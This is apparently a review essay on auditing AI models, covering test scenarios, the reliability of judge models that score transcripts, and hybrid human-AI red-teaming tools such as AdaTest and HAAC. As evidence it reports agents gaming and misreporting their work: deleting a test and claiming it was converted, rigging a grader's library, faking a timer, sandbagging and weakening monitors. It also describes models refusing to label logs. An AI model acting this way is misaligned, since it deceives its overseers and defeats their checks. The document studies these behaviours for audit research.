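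People also write repetitive tests, as the WeAudit students did, and their tests can fail to measure what they are meant to. For example, names on a résumé can convey class as well as race.

People may have an advantage with blind spots, because they did not go through the target's training. The student who compared pictures of Pakistani and Indian people drew on life experience that no auditor model has. But people who are similar also overlook the same things. None of these studies compared the validity of tests that people and models wrote for the same behaviour, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

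Tests can also come from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method in which researchers take the beginnings of real conversations, remove identifying details and let a new model continue them. Models then suspect a test about as rarely as they do in ordinary traffic. But Li and colleagues found that even when they replaced the last nine messages of a conversation, judges' ratings still depended on which family of model had taken part in the original.

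Developers have such conversations in bulk, while outside auditors usually have to ask for them. The logs also contain only situations that have already come up. A company that wants to know how a model would behave in charge of a safety laboratory before giving it the job still needs someone to invent a test scenario.

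## How far can a model's scoring be trusted?

Every audit involves reading transcripts to decide which ones contain a failure, whether people or models wrote the tests. In a large audit, a judge model does most of this reading, so its mistakes end up in the results.

### Scores and human labels

The form of a judge model's verdict depends on its rubric. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions by AI agents. One rubric covers overselling, which means making work sound more finished or better checked than it is. It defines the behaviour and gives a procedure for deciding whether it is present, along with worked examples. The judge records whether the agent oversold its work, whether that decision was a "tough call" and whether the case was severe. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted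 it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

Other judges give a number. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, had judges score transcripts from 0 to 10 and give a reason. Because the transcripts could be very long, METR cut them into pieces and repeated the first five messages with each piece so that the judge always had the task in front of it. A person then picks a threshold, and every transcript that scores above it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms.

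To find out how often a judge is wrong, researchers have people label some of the transcripts it scored. Suppose people find failures in 100 of 10,000 transcripts. The judge flags 80 of those 100 (a recall of 80%) and also flags 495 of the other 9,900 (a false-positive rate of 5%).

| People's label | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

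The judge and the people agree on 9,485 transcripts, or about 95%. That is lower than the 99% agreement a judge would reach by never flagging anything.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge flagged the same number of transcripts at random. The judge flags 5.75% of transcripts and the people flag 1%, so pₑ is 0.0575 × 0.01 + 0.9425 × 0.99, or about 0.934. Kappa is then about 0.22, compared with 0 for the judge that never flags anything. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

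Kappa depends on how common failures are. If half the transcripts contained failures, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.75. A kappa from a sample with many failures is therefore a poor guide to the judge's performance on ordinary traffic. Recall and the false-positive rate transfer better between samples, as long as the cases in both are about equally hard to judge.

### METR's test, one year later

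METR's labelled collection, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. It concentrates on reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can, for instance to hide a dangerous ability.

People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. METR treats the other 8,229 as harmless but estimates that about 6% of them are not. A perfect judge would flag that 6% and be marked wrong for false positives, so METR tested its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

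METR thought its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 with two of the original judges (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three others (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same false-positive rate, the best judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

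The improvement may not come from newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, and GPT-5 was already the best judge in METR's test. If that is right, the gain came from something else, such as the settings or the sample. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so both estimates are imprecise.

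All the judges recognized the cheating in a case where OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. The model altered a software library it shared with the grading program so that every answer would pass. Hall and Thompson's judges missed some trickier cases, but judges can also miss blatant ones. In METR's original test, an agent that had to make a program faster instead changed the clock, so that a run seemed to take a thousandth of the real time. The judge, o4-mini, gave this a 0 and explained that the agent had improved the program "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". Anyone who read only that explanation would have wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't tampered with the timing.

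Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to do it, but stayed close to METR's wording to keep the comparison fair. Refusals can also distort an audit's results, because a program that counts refused transcripts as unflagged makes the target look better.

MALT covers only benchmark tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions that agents took while working for real users. Overall, they found that trying to catch more of the genuine problems meant reviewing more false alarms.

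The reward-hacking figure is probably higher than it would be for reward hacking in general. METR found its examples through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so the test leaves out hacks that those methods missed.

The sandbagging figure is even weaker evidence. METR found hardly any natural examples, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from its reasoning. The intent was often still obvious in the edited reasoning, which included lines such as "Since I want to be a weaker model, I should". When METR hid the reasoning, its judges got worse at detecting sandbagging. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative might not reveal its intent so clearly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under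 certain conditions. A second team could study the models' internal activity and train them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

### What a flag is worth

About 62% of MALT's reviewed transcripts contain one of the labelled behaviours, but METR warns against reading such figures as real rates. Misbehaviour is usually much rarer. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset, and severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission, in 1.9%. In coding sessions at Zhang's organization, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%.

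The 1% in the table above is therefore realistic. The judge flags 575 transcripts, of which 80 are real failures, so its precision is 14% and a reviewer opens about seven flagged transcripts for each failure found. Raising recall to 98% would increase precision only to about 17%, while reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to 45%. OpenTools reports a better ratio from Hall and Thompson's study, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A judge with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of the transcripts were bad.

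Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but "extremely useful" for estimating how common a behaviour is. The first claim is plainly right, since the judge in the example misses 20 failures out of 100, but the second needs qualifying.

The raw flag rate is 5.75%, almost six times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates rare outcomes and understates common ones. They correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

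prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. If the auditor instead believes the false-positive rate is 4%, the estimate becomes (5.75 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 2.3%. At 6%, the estimate is negative. False alarms produce about six times as many flags as real failures do, so a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. An error in the assumed recall matters much less, since an auditor who assumes 70% instead of 80% still gets 1.15%.

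A false-positive rate of 5%, estimated from MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts, has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. Across that range, the estimated prevalence runs from below zero to 2.7%. To reduce the margin to one point, people would have to label about 1,800 harmless transcripts. If they instead labelled 1,800 randomly chosen transcripts from the audit itself, they could estimate the 1% prevalence to within half a point without using a judge.

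A judge with a 5% false-positive rate therefore measures rare behaviours poorly and common ones better. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers as correct. About 200 human labels are enough there for a confidence interval less than ten points wide. An interval of that width would be informative about a common behaviour but useless for one that occurs in 1% of cases. Lee and colleagues also recommend labelling more of whichever kind of case contributes most to the uncertainty. For a rare failure, this means having people read mostly harmless transcripts.

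Hall and Thompson's view holds up better if the auditor uses a stricter threshold. Suppose the judge then catches only half the failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, and flags about 0.6% of all transcripts. An auditor who assumes a false-positive rate of zero would estimate a prevalence of 1.2%, and one who assumes 0.2% would estimate 0.8%. Both estimates are close to the true prevalence of about 1%.

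Zhang's severe category seems to work this way, because Zhang refined the rubrics specifically to avoid false positives in severe cases. The judges flagged at most 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe, so their false-positive rate on those sessions can hardly have been higher than that. If the rate was similar on the public dataset, most of the cases flagged as severe there were real. This doesn't show how many cases the judges missed.

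A strict judge can miss many defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions and detected only about 20% of the defect patterns. In one set of results, it flagged nothing. If a judge never detects a certain kind of defect, scoring more transcripts won't make that defect show up in its flag rate. The correction formula can't reliably make up for such low recall, because its estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With 20% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a one-point error in estimating the false-positive rate shifts the estimated prevalence by more than six points.

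METR's judges would also be hard to adjust by moving the score threshold, because almost all their scores were 0 or 10. Raising the threshold from 4 to 7, for example, would change few verdicts.

Judges are more reliable for detecting whether a behaviour has become more common. If the flag rate rises from 5.75% to 6.5%, the formula implies that prevalence has risen by one percentage point. An auditor who wrongly believes that the false-positive rate is 4% gets almost the same increase, because the error shifts both estimates by about the same amount. The comparison works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both periods.

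### When the judge's mistakes change

Changing the rubric can change those mistakes. METR labelled a transcript as reward hacking if the agent attempted a hack, even if the hack failed. A rubric that required success would have reversed some of those labels. METR also used the same prompt for every judge and did little to improve it, and suspects that this is why the Claude models performed rather poorly. A ranking of judges may therefore partly reflect which models the prompt suited.

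One remedy is to make the rubric specific to each test. Simula's *SimpleAudit*, an open-source auditing tool, lets users list the behaviour they expect in a scenario. For a question about antibiotics, a user might specify that the target should refuse to give a dosage but still discuss antibiotics in general. Given only a general instruction to look for unsafe answers, one judge might penalize the target for discussing antibiotics at all, while another might penalize it for refusing to.

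Training a model against a judge can also make the judge's scores misleading, even if the judge scores ordinary transcripts well. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit better. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked on a Petri-based score, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. When they rewarded it for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, but they also had to include harmless targets to keep false positives low.

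A judge may also favour its own output or that of related models, which would undermine comparisons between companies. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of transcripts, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts from either. It catches 80% of the failures of a competitor's model but only 60% of those of a model from its own family, so it flags 12.5% and 10.5% of their transcripts respectively. If the auditor corrects both rates assuming 80% recall, the estimated failure rate is a correct 10% for the competitor's model but 7.3% for the related model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* attributes this kind of error to the assumption that a judge errs in the same way on every model.

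There is little recent evidence on how large this preference is in audits. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) lists self-enhancement among the known biases of judge models, and Hall and Thompson raise the question without testing it. Gupta and colleagues found some self-preference in Claude models in 2025, and Li and colleagues found hardly any in 2026 when judges assessed realism, but neither experiment tested judgements of misconduct. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That agent also came from OpenAI, but the model might have done the same with a competitor's agent.

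A direct test would be fairly simple. Judges from several companies could score the same human-labelled transcripts from each company's models, and researchers could compare each judge's recall and false-positive rate on its own company's models with its rates on the others. Until researchers have tested a particular judge this way, an auditor comparing two companies' models would do well to use a judge from a third company.

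### Checking scores without labels

All of these corrections need human labels, which an auditor may not have. Gautam and colleagues consider a Norwegian public agency that wants to choose between two language models. No benchmark tests the safety of models in Norwegian public services, and building one may cost more than the agency can afford.

They propose using SimpleAudit with a fixed set of scenarios. An auditor model questions the target, and a judge grades each conversation from 0 (critical) to 4 (pass). The score is

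score = 100 × (sum of grades) / (4 × number of scenarios)

SimpleAudit reports the share of critical failures separately, because a good average can hide them. The researchers require the scores to pass three checks rather than agree with human labels.

The first is responsiveness, meaning the score must change when safety changes. The researchers compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which no longer have the internal direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model had a probability between 0.89 and 1.00 of scoring higher than a random run of the abliterated one.

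The second check is whether the score depends more on the target than on the judge. If the judge has the larger effect, the score mainly measures the judge. The researchers varied the target, auditor and judge, and calculated a partial η² for each. This is the share of variation that one factor explains after setting aside what the others explain, so the three shares can add up to more than 1. The target had the largest share, at 0.52, followed by the auditor at 0.28 and the judge at 0.25.

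Some judges were still unusable. The researchers counted how often a smaller judge gave a mild grade or a pass to a failure that GPT-5 rated severe. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so 44% of the time. The rate was about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters, and 4% when the researchers compared GPT-5 with itself. This measures agreement with a stronger model, so it doesn't count failures that GPT-5 also overlooks.

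Judges that disagreed usually differed by one grade, and much of this disagreement disappears when the same judge compares two targets. Differences between auditors do not disappear this way. A very strong auditor got even the safe models to fail, which left little difference between the models' scores. An auditor that is excellent at finding failures can therefore be a bad choice for deciding which of two models is safer.

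The third check, of reproducibility, doesn't support Gautam and colleagues' view that ten runs are enough. For ordinary models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs differed by only 0.9. But the nine runs are among the ten, so leaving one run out moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9. The difference would shrink by this factor however erratic the tool was. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, a score from ten fresh runs would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points.

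That test used only eight scenarios. When the researchers used 36 to compare Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3, the scores varied less. For the two largest versions of Borealis, the standard deviations between runs were 4.4 and 5.0 points, so a ten-run average has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The largest Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size, which is probably a real difference if Gemma's scores varied about as much. It also had fewer critical failures overall, 15.3% against 22.8%, but more in the scenarios about language. The judge and auditor were both versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so neither candidate was scored by a closely related model.

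Gautam and colleagues applied the same three checks to Petri, and at least one of its 38 dimensions, "concerning", passed them all. Others failed, in some cases because they measured something unrelated to safety or never registered anything.

A judge can pass the checks and still lack construct validity, meaning that its scores don't measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a judge that gave full marks whenever the target refused and zero whenever it answered would separate ordinary models from abliterated ones almost perfectly, because abliteration removes refusals. Its scores would also depend mainly on the target and vary little between runs. But it would give full marks to a benefits chatbot that refused to tell anyone how to claim benefits.

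Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast can test only safety differences that come from training a model to refuse, and they suggest trying the checks on deliberately bad scoring tools. They leave people who know the particular service to decide whether the scenarios cover what could go wrong there. For the Norwegian agency, those people would also have to decide whether the largest Borealis model, which scored 43.7 out of 100, is good enough to put in front of the public.

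## How can people and models share the work, and what happens to human judgement?

The Norwegian agency's staff would check the scenarios before the test and weigh the score afterwards. In other hybrid audits, a person and a model work on the test together. The model suggests a question and the person decides whether to ask it, or the model flags a reply and the person decides whether it is a failure. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result from this bias, following wrong advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag.

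### A model proposes, a person filters

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, an early design for sharing the work. The design starts from the observation that people can quickly tell whether a test is valid but are slow to write new ones, while a language model can write hundreds, many of them invalid.

One of their targets was a Microsoft program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. The auditor starts with a few neutral statements about identity, such as "I am an Asian man", which the program labels correctly. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, then receives about seven existing tests and typically writes between 25 and 150 new ones. The tests closest to failing usually go near the end of the list, where they influence GPT-3's writing most. Software runs the new tests through the program and sorts them by how strongly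 it leans towards "negative", so the auditor only has to read the top few.

The list includes "I am a racial minority", which the auditor keeps because the target should not treat a neutral fact as negative. The auditor throws out another sentence on the list, "I am tired of being silenced", because it is negative. The auditor files the valid tests under topics such as race and immigration, and chooses one topic for the next round. GPT-3 builds on the tests in that topic to generate new ones, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", which the target also gets wrong.

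Over several rounds, the tests reveal clearer failures. One user began with "This is not good", which the target gave no chance of being positive. After two more suggestions, about pizza and escargot, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the target rated positive with 94% confidence.

Ten experts tried AdaTest and CheckList, an older tool for writing tests by hand, for eight minutes per task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another experiment, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political comments that a content filter would flag as toxic. Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* reports that they found about 1.5 failures a minute with AdaTest and 0.15 without it. They always used the manual tool first, so practice may explain part of the tenfold difference, though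 probably not most of it.

These experiments compared AdaTest with people writing tests by hand, so they do not show how much human filtering added to what GPT-3 could have done alone. Some evidence suggests that who does the filtering matters. Half of the 24 testers were progressives and half were conservatives, and each tested comments from both sides. Raters who shared the political view being tested accepted the tests as realistic about twice as often when the tester also held that view.

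### Letting the person steer

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues thought the model took over too quickly in AdaTest. The auditor could choose among suggestions but could not tell GPT-3 what to look for. Their version, AdaTest++, added a box for plain-language requests, a map of the topics covered so far, and a "Not sure" option beside "Pass" and "Fail".

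It also offered templates for requests, based on how six researchers in algorithmic harm approached an audit. One researcher saw a model label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive and guessed that the cheerful first half caused the error. A template lets a less experienced auditor test such a guess by keeping part of the sentence and having GPT-3 write the rest.

Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three to audit a sentiment classifier and three to audit a question-answering bot. They found about 0.8 failures a minute, which is within the range for the original AdaTest, although their tasks were broader. GPT-3 wrote 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot. The bot also ran on GPT-3, so in that audit GPT-3 wrote tests that exposed its own failures. In one failing test, the bot was asked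 for proof that the Earth is round and replied that there was no scientific proof.

The auditors' ideas remained fairly varied. They created 27 topics, only two of which overlapped. They often started from something personal, such as a child's maths book lying nearby, and relied more on the templates later. One auditor used their knowledge of gender bias and GPT-3's fluency to generate news about female priests, and found two failures.

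Steering the model also made it easier for auditors to collect evidence for what they already believed. Two auditors who suspected that the bot could not do arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Another asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons to compare. If the classifier labels both kinds negative, the word "Mormons" may be causing the label, but an auditor who collects only hostile sentences can't tell. Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Their study had six users and no comparison group, so it shows that confirmation bias happens, but not how often or whether AdaTest++ makes it worse.

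### HAAC, stage by stage

AdaTest and AdaTest++ mainly help people write tests. HAAC, which Park and colleagues described in September 2026, divides the whole audit between people and models. Park and colleagues based the division on earlier research into audits by ordinary users, including WeAudit, and on 15 consultations with three people who audit AI systems in e-commerce. The system audited in their study was a chatbot that recommends products.

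Suppose an auditor poses as a woman shopping for supplements and wants to find safety failures. HAAC's Scenario Generator offers three opening messages. One might ask what her mother, who can no longer afford her medication, could take for her blood sugar. Each message comes with a named tactic, such as emotional pressure, and a sentence about what it might expose. The auditor sends one of the messages as written, edits one first or writes a new one, then reads the reply and decides whether to continue.

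Once the auditor ends the conversation, the Detector reads it and reports any failure, with a type, an explanation and a risk level. The Report Generator then drafts three or four sentences for the auditor to edit. Finally, the Synthesizer sorts reports from many auditors for the company's staff.

| Activity | Role of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explore: choose what to send | Augmented (Scenario Generator) | People rely on intuition, and beginners know few tactics |
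| Inspect: read the reply and choose the next step | Reserved for the auditor | The auditor should control how the conversation develops |
| Reflect: identify failures | Augmented (Detector) | One harmful sentence is easy to miss, but models are unreliable at judging harm in context |
| Report: write up the finding | Augmented (Report Generator) | Writing is tedious, so people leave out valid findings |
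| Synthesize: combine reports | Automated (Synthesizer) | Some patterns are visible only across many audits |
| Review: decide what matters | Reserved for the company's staff | Somebody has to judge which findings deserve action |

Park and colleagues present this as one possible way to divide the work. The label "augmented" only means that a person could reject the model's suggestion, whether or not people do so in practice.

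### Seventy-one students and a shopping assistant

In February 2026, 71 students from one university course audited the shopping assistant twice for 12 minutes each, once with help from the Scenario Generator, Detector and Report Generator and once without. About half had the help in their first session. Most had never done red teaming.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
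| Successful probes, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Probes rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The success rate rose by far more than chance would explain, but not for every student. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 had no successes with or without it. The small increase in the number of failure types was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

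Although individuals tried more strategies, the group as a whole found no new strategies or failure types. It had little room to do so, because the students had already covered every category on the researchers' list without help. The Scenario Generator also drew its tactics from that list, so it was unlikely to produce a new kind of attack. The median number of students who tried each strategy did rise, from 10 to 21.5. This increase would matter more to a company with three auditors than to one with 71, since three people working alone could easily miss several strategies.

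The suggestions helped most when a student had no idea where to start. Twenty-four students said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined, while ten thought their own attacks were more creative or effective. Six described anchoring, in which an early example limits what a person thinks of next. One wrote that after using a few suggestions, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style".

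Copying a style may help. With help available, the messages students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted session. The generated messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, but their advantage over the students' own messages could be due to chance. If the generated messages had done no better than the students' own, about 70% of the overall improvement would remain. Students may have learned tactics from the suggestions, or the Detector may have led them to label as failures some replies they would otherwise have accepted.

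### What counted as a success?

The students decided whether an attack had worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then extracted each verdict from their written reflections and final reports. It was told not to judge the assistant's reply. An attack counted as a success if the student described a real problem that the assistant had caused.

By this measure, 51 of the 310 assisted probes (16.5%) succeeded. But the Detector flagged a failure on 275 of the 310 (88.7%), so at least 224 flagged probes did not count as successes. Park and colleagues do not explain the gap.

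The two figures probably differ partly because they measure different things. The Detector looked for any of eight types of failure, including overconfidence, whereas the success rate depended on whether the student concluded that the attack had worked. Suppose the assistant refuses to recommend supplements in place of medication but adds that a certain glucose monitor is the most accurate on the market. The Detector could flag the claim about the monitor as overconfident, while the student reports that the assistant handled the request well.

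Many of the Detector's flags may also have been wrong. One student said it "wanted to over report", and another complained that it marked safe conversations as unsafe. If the students' verdicts were all correct, the Detector's precision was at most 19%, and it flagged at least 86% of the unsuccessful probes. But the students were beginners and had 12 minutes, so they may have missed some real failures.

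These explanations don't fully account for the count of 51 successes. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without editing them, and the Report Generator received the Detector's verdict before writing each draft. If the Detector flagged those conversations as often as the rest, about 133 of the unedited drafts were based on a verdict of failure. One would expect GPT-5.2 to find well over 51 successes in them. Perhaps it gave more weight to the students' own reflections, or perhaps many drafts described the assistant's behaviour as good despite the flag. Checking this would require reading the reports.

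The comparison between the two sessions is therefore less reliable than it looks. The help could have raised the success rate by producing better attacks, by making students notice more failures, or by making them too quick to call something a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the help may have affected how students interpreted the replies, and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved help.

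That would still not show which aid made the difference, because the students had either all three or none. A further experiment could switch on the aids one at a time. It should also use a target from another company, since the aids and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 and may have had the same blind spots. It should include professionals too, who already know the common tactics and might gain less from the Scenario Generator.

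### When agreement is not independent

On the 275 flagged probes, students entered the same failure category as the Detector 264 times (96%) and the same severity 222 times (81%). These matches may be weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear, because students seem to have filled in the severity even when an attack failed. In the unassisted session they rated 35 probes high or critical, although only 11 had succeeded. A student who entered the same category as the Detector therefore did not necessarily agree that the assistant had failed.

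Some students would have chosen the same category without seeing the Detector's answer. To estimate how many, the researchers could run the Detector on the 248 unassisted probes and compare its categories with those the students chose alone. The 96% would be unremarkable if the two matched 90% of the time, but a 40% match would mean the Detector had probably changed many answers.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing GPT-4's suggestions affects the labels people choose. People assigned themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The group's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when nobody saw its suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when people did, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people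 that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the data. When people labelled excerpts without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 mentions. With suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second. People felt more confident with GPT-4's suggestions, but they took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, partly because they also had to rate how useful the suggestions were.

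Schroeder and colleagues hired online workers for the vaccine task, which had several reasonable answers. Experts looking for a clear-cut failure, such as a deleted file, might be harder to sway. But many audit judgements, such as whether a sales pitch is manipulative or a reply is overconfident, are more like the vaccine task.

This kind of influence can also make a judge model look more accurate than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. The same could happen in an audit. Suppose a judge catches 60 of 100 failures, and the people checking it can see its verdicts. If they overlook half of the 40 failures it missed, they will count only 80 failures and put its recall at 75% instead of 60%.

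The students' reports raise a similar problem. The AI drafts were longer than the reports students wrote alone, and possibly more useful, but their length doesn't show that the auditor thought harder. One student felt more connected to the unassisted reports and said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Someone who receives an unedited draft under a student's name could easily mistake it for the student's own account.

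Models can become anchored too, as the AuditBench agent did when it started from Petri's transcripts. Replacing the person with another model therefore may not make the second opinion independent.

### What staff needed before acting

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work at or with one e-commerce company and evaluate AI or manage its risks. Each tried the auditing tool, read some of the students' reports and explored a dashboard that grouped the results by attack strategy, failure type and product.

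They all wanted an overview first, but disagreed about which findings to pursue next. One looked at the most common failures and asked whether they came from the model or from a missing moderation filter. Another would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. A third considered severity before frequency, which is sensible if the severity ratings are sound. But the students' ratings matched the Detector's 81% of the time, so this person might unknowingly have been following the Detector's priorities.

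The dashboard shows both judgements when the auditor and the Detector disagree. This helps, but it can't show whether a student who agreed had thought carefully or simply accepted the answer. Park and colleagues recommend also recording which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the agents and the target were used.

The interviewees wanted to know what the audit had covered, including the attacks that failed. They also asked when somebody had last updated the Scenario Generator's tactics and whether its messages were becoming too similar. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents". A count of the failures found would leave out this extra work.

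Above all, they wanted to repeat a successful attack after the company tried to fix the problem. This requires the whole sequence of messages, the reason for calling the result a failure, and an unchanged Detector.

Even repeating the same tests exactly can miss new mistakes, as AdaTest had already shown. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment model that had been labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative. The retrained model passed the old tests, but it now often labelled strong opinions as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". A new round of testing exposed the mistake. A company should therefore keep the old attacks and have its auditors look for new ones.

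### Remedies for automation bias

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the usual remedies into two groups. Some get people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others help people understand how reliable the AI is, for instance by explaining its answers or showing its confidence. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone.

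Cognitive forcing is one way to get people to think for themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which people see the case and make their own prediction before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that also showed people the model's answers only after they had given their own, and the model still caught some examples they had overlooked. The project used this order as a precaution and did not compare it with showing the model's answers first.

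Cognitive forcing is meant to make people stop and think before they accept an AI's work, and how well it works depends on the design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs on people who were checking AI-written plans and drafts for errors. People over-relied on the AI least often with a design called "Assumptions" and most often with one called "WhatIf", and these were the only two designs that differed significantly. A company can't assume that adding a pause for thought will work.

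Another approach is to show people the evidence but hide the AI's verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People checked sentences written by Gemini for factual errors, a task much like scoring an audit. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work and looked at the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

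When the assistant was right, people were correct 71.3% of the time with no help, 79.3% when they saw its search results and quotations, and 84% to 86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. When the assistant was wrong, the quotations did no harm, as people were correct 64.0% of the time with them and 61.5% without. But people who saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than people with no help. Accuracy fell when reasoning or a confidence score accompanied the verdict, while the verdict alone caused no significant harm. HAAC's Detector also gives its verdict with an explanation, so it may have a similar effect.

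In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall than working alone. If auditors improve in the same way, a company that tests an aid on new recruits should test it again a few months later.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Showing two answers therefore did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have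 a person check its answers.

The researchers also had the AI split questions into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts on which it was least confident. This helped with some long reading and research tasks but made no difference on three deception-detection tests. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI's smaller questions covered what a conversation was about rather than the signs that a speaker was being deceptive. An auditor looking for a lying model could run into the same problem.

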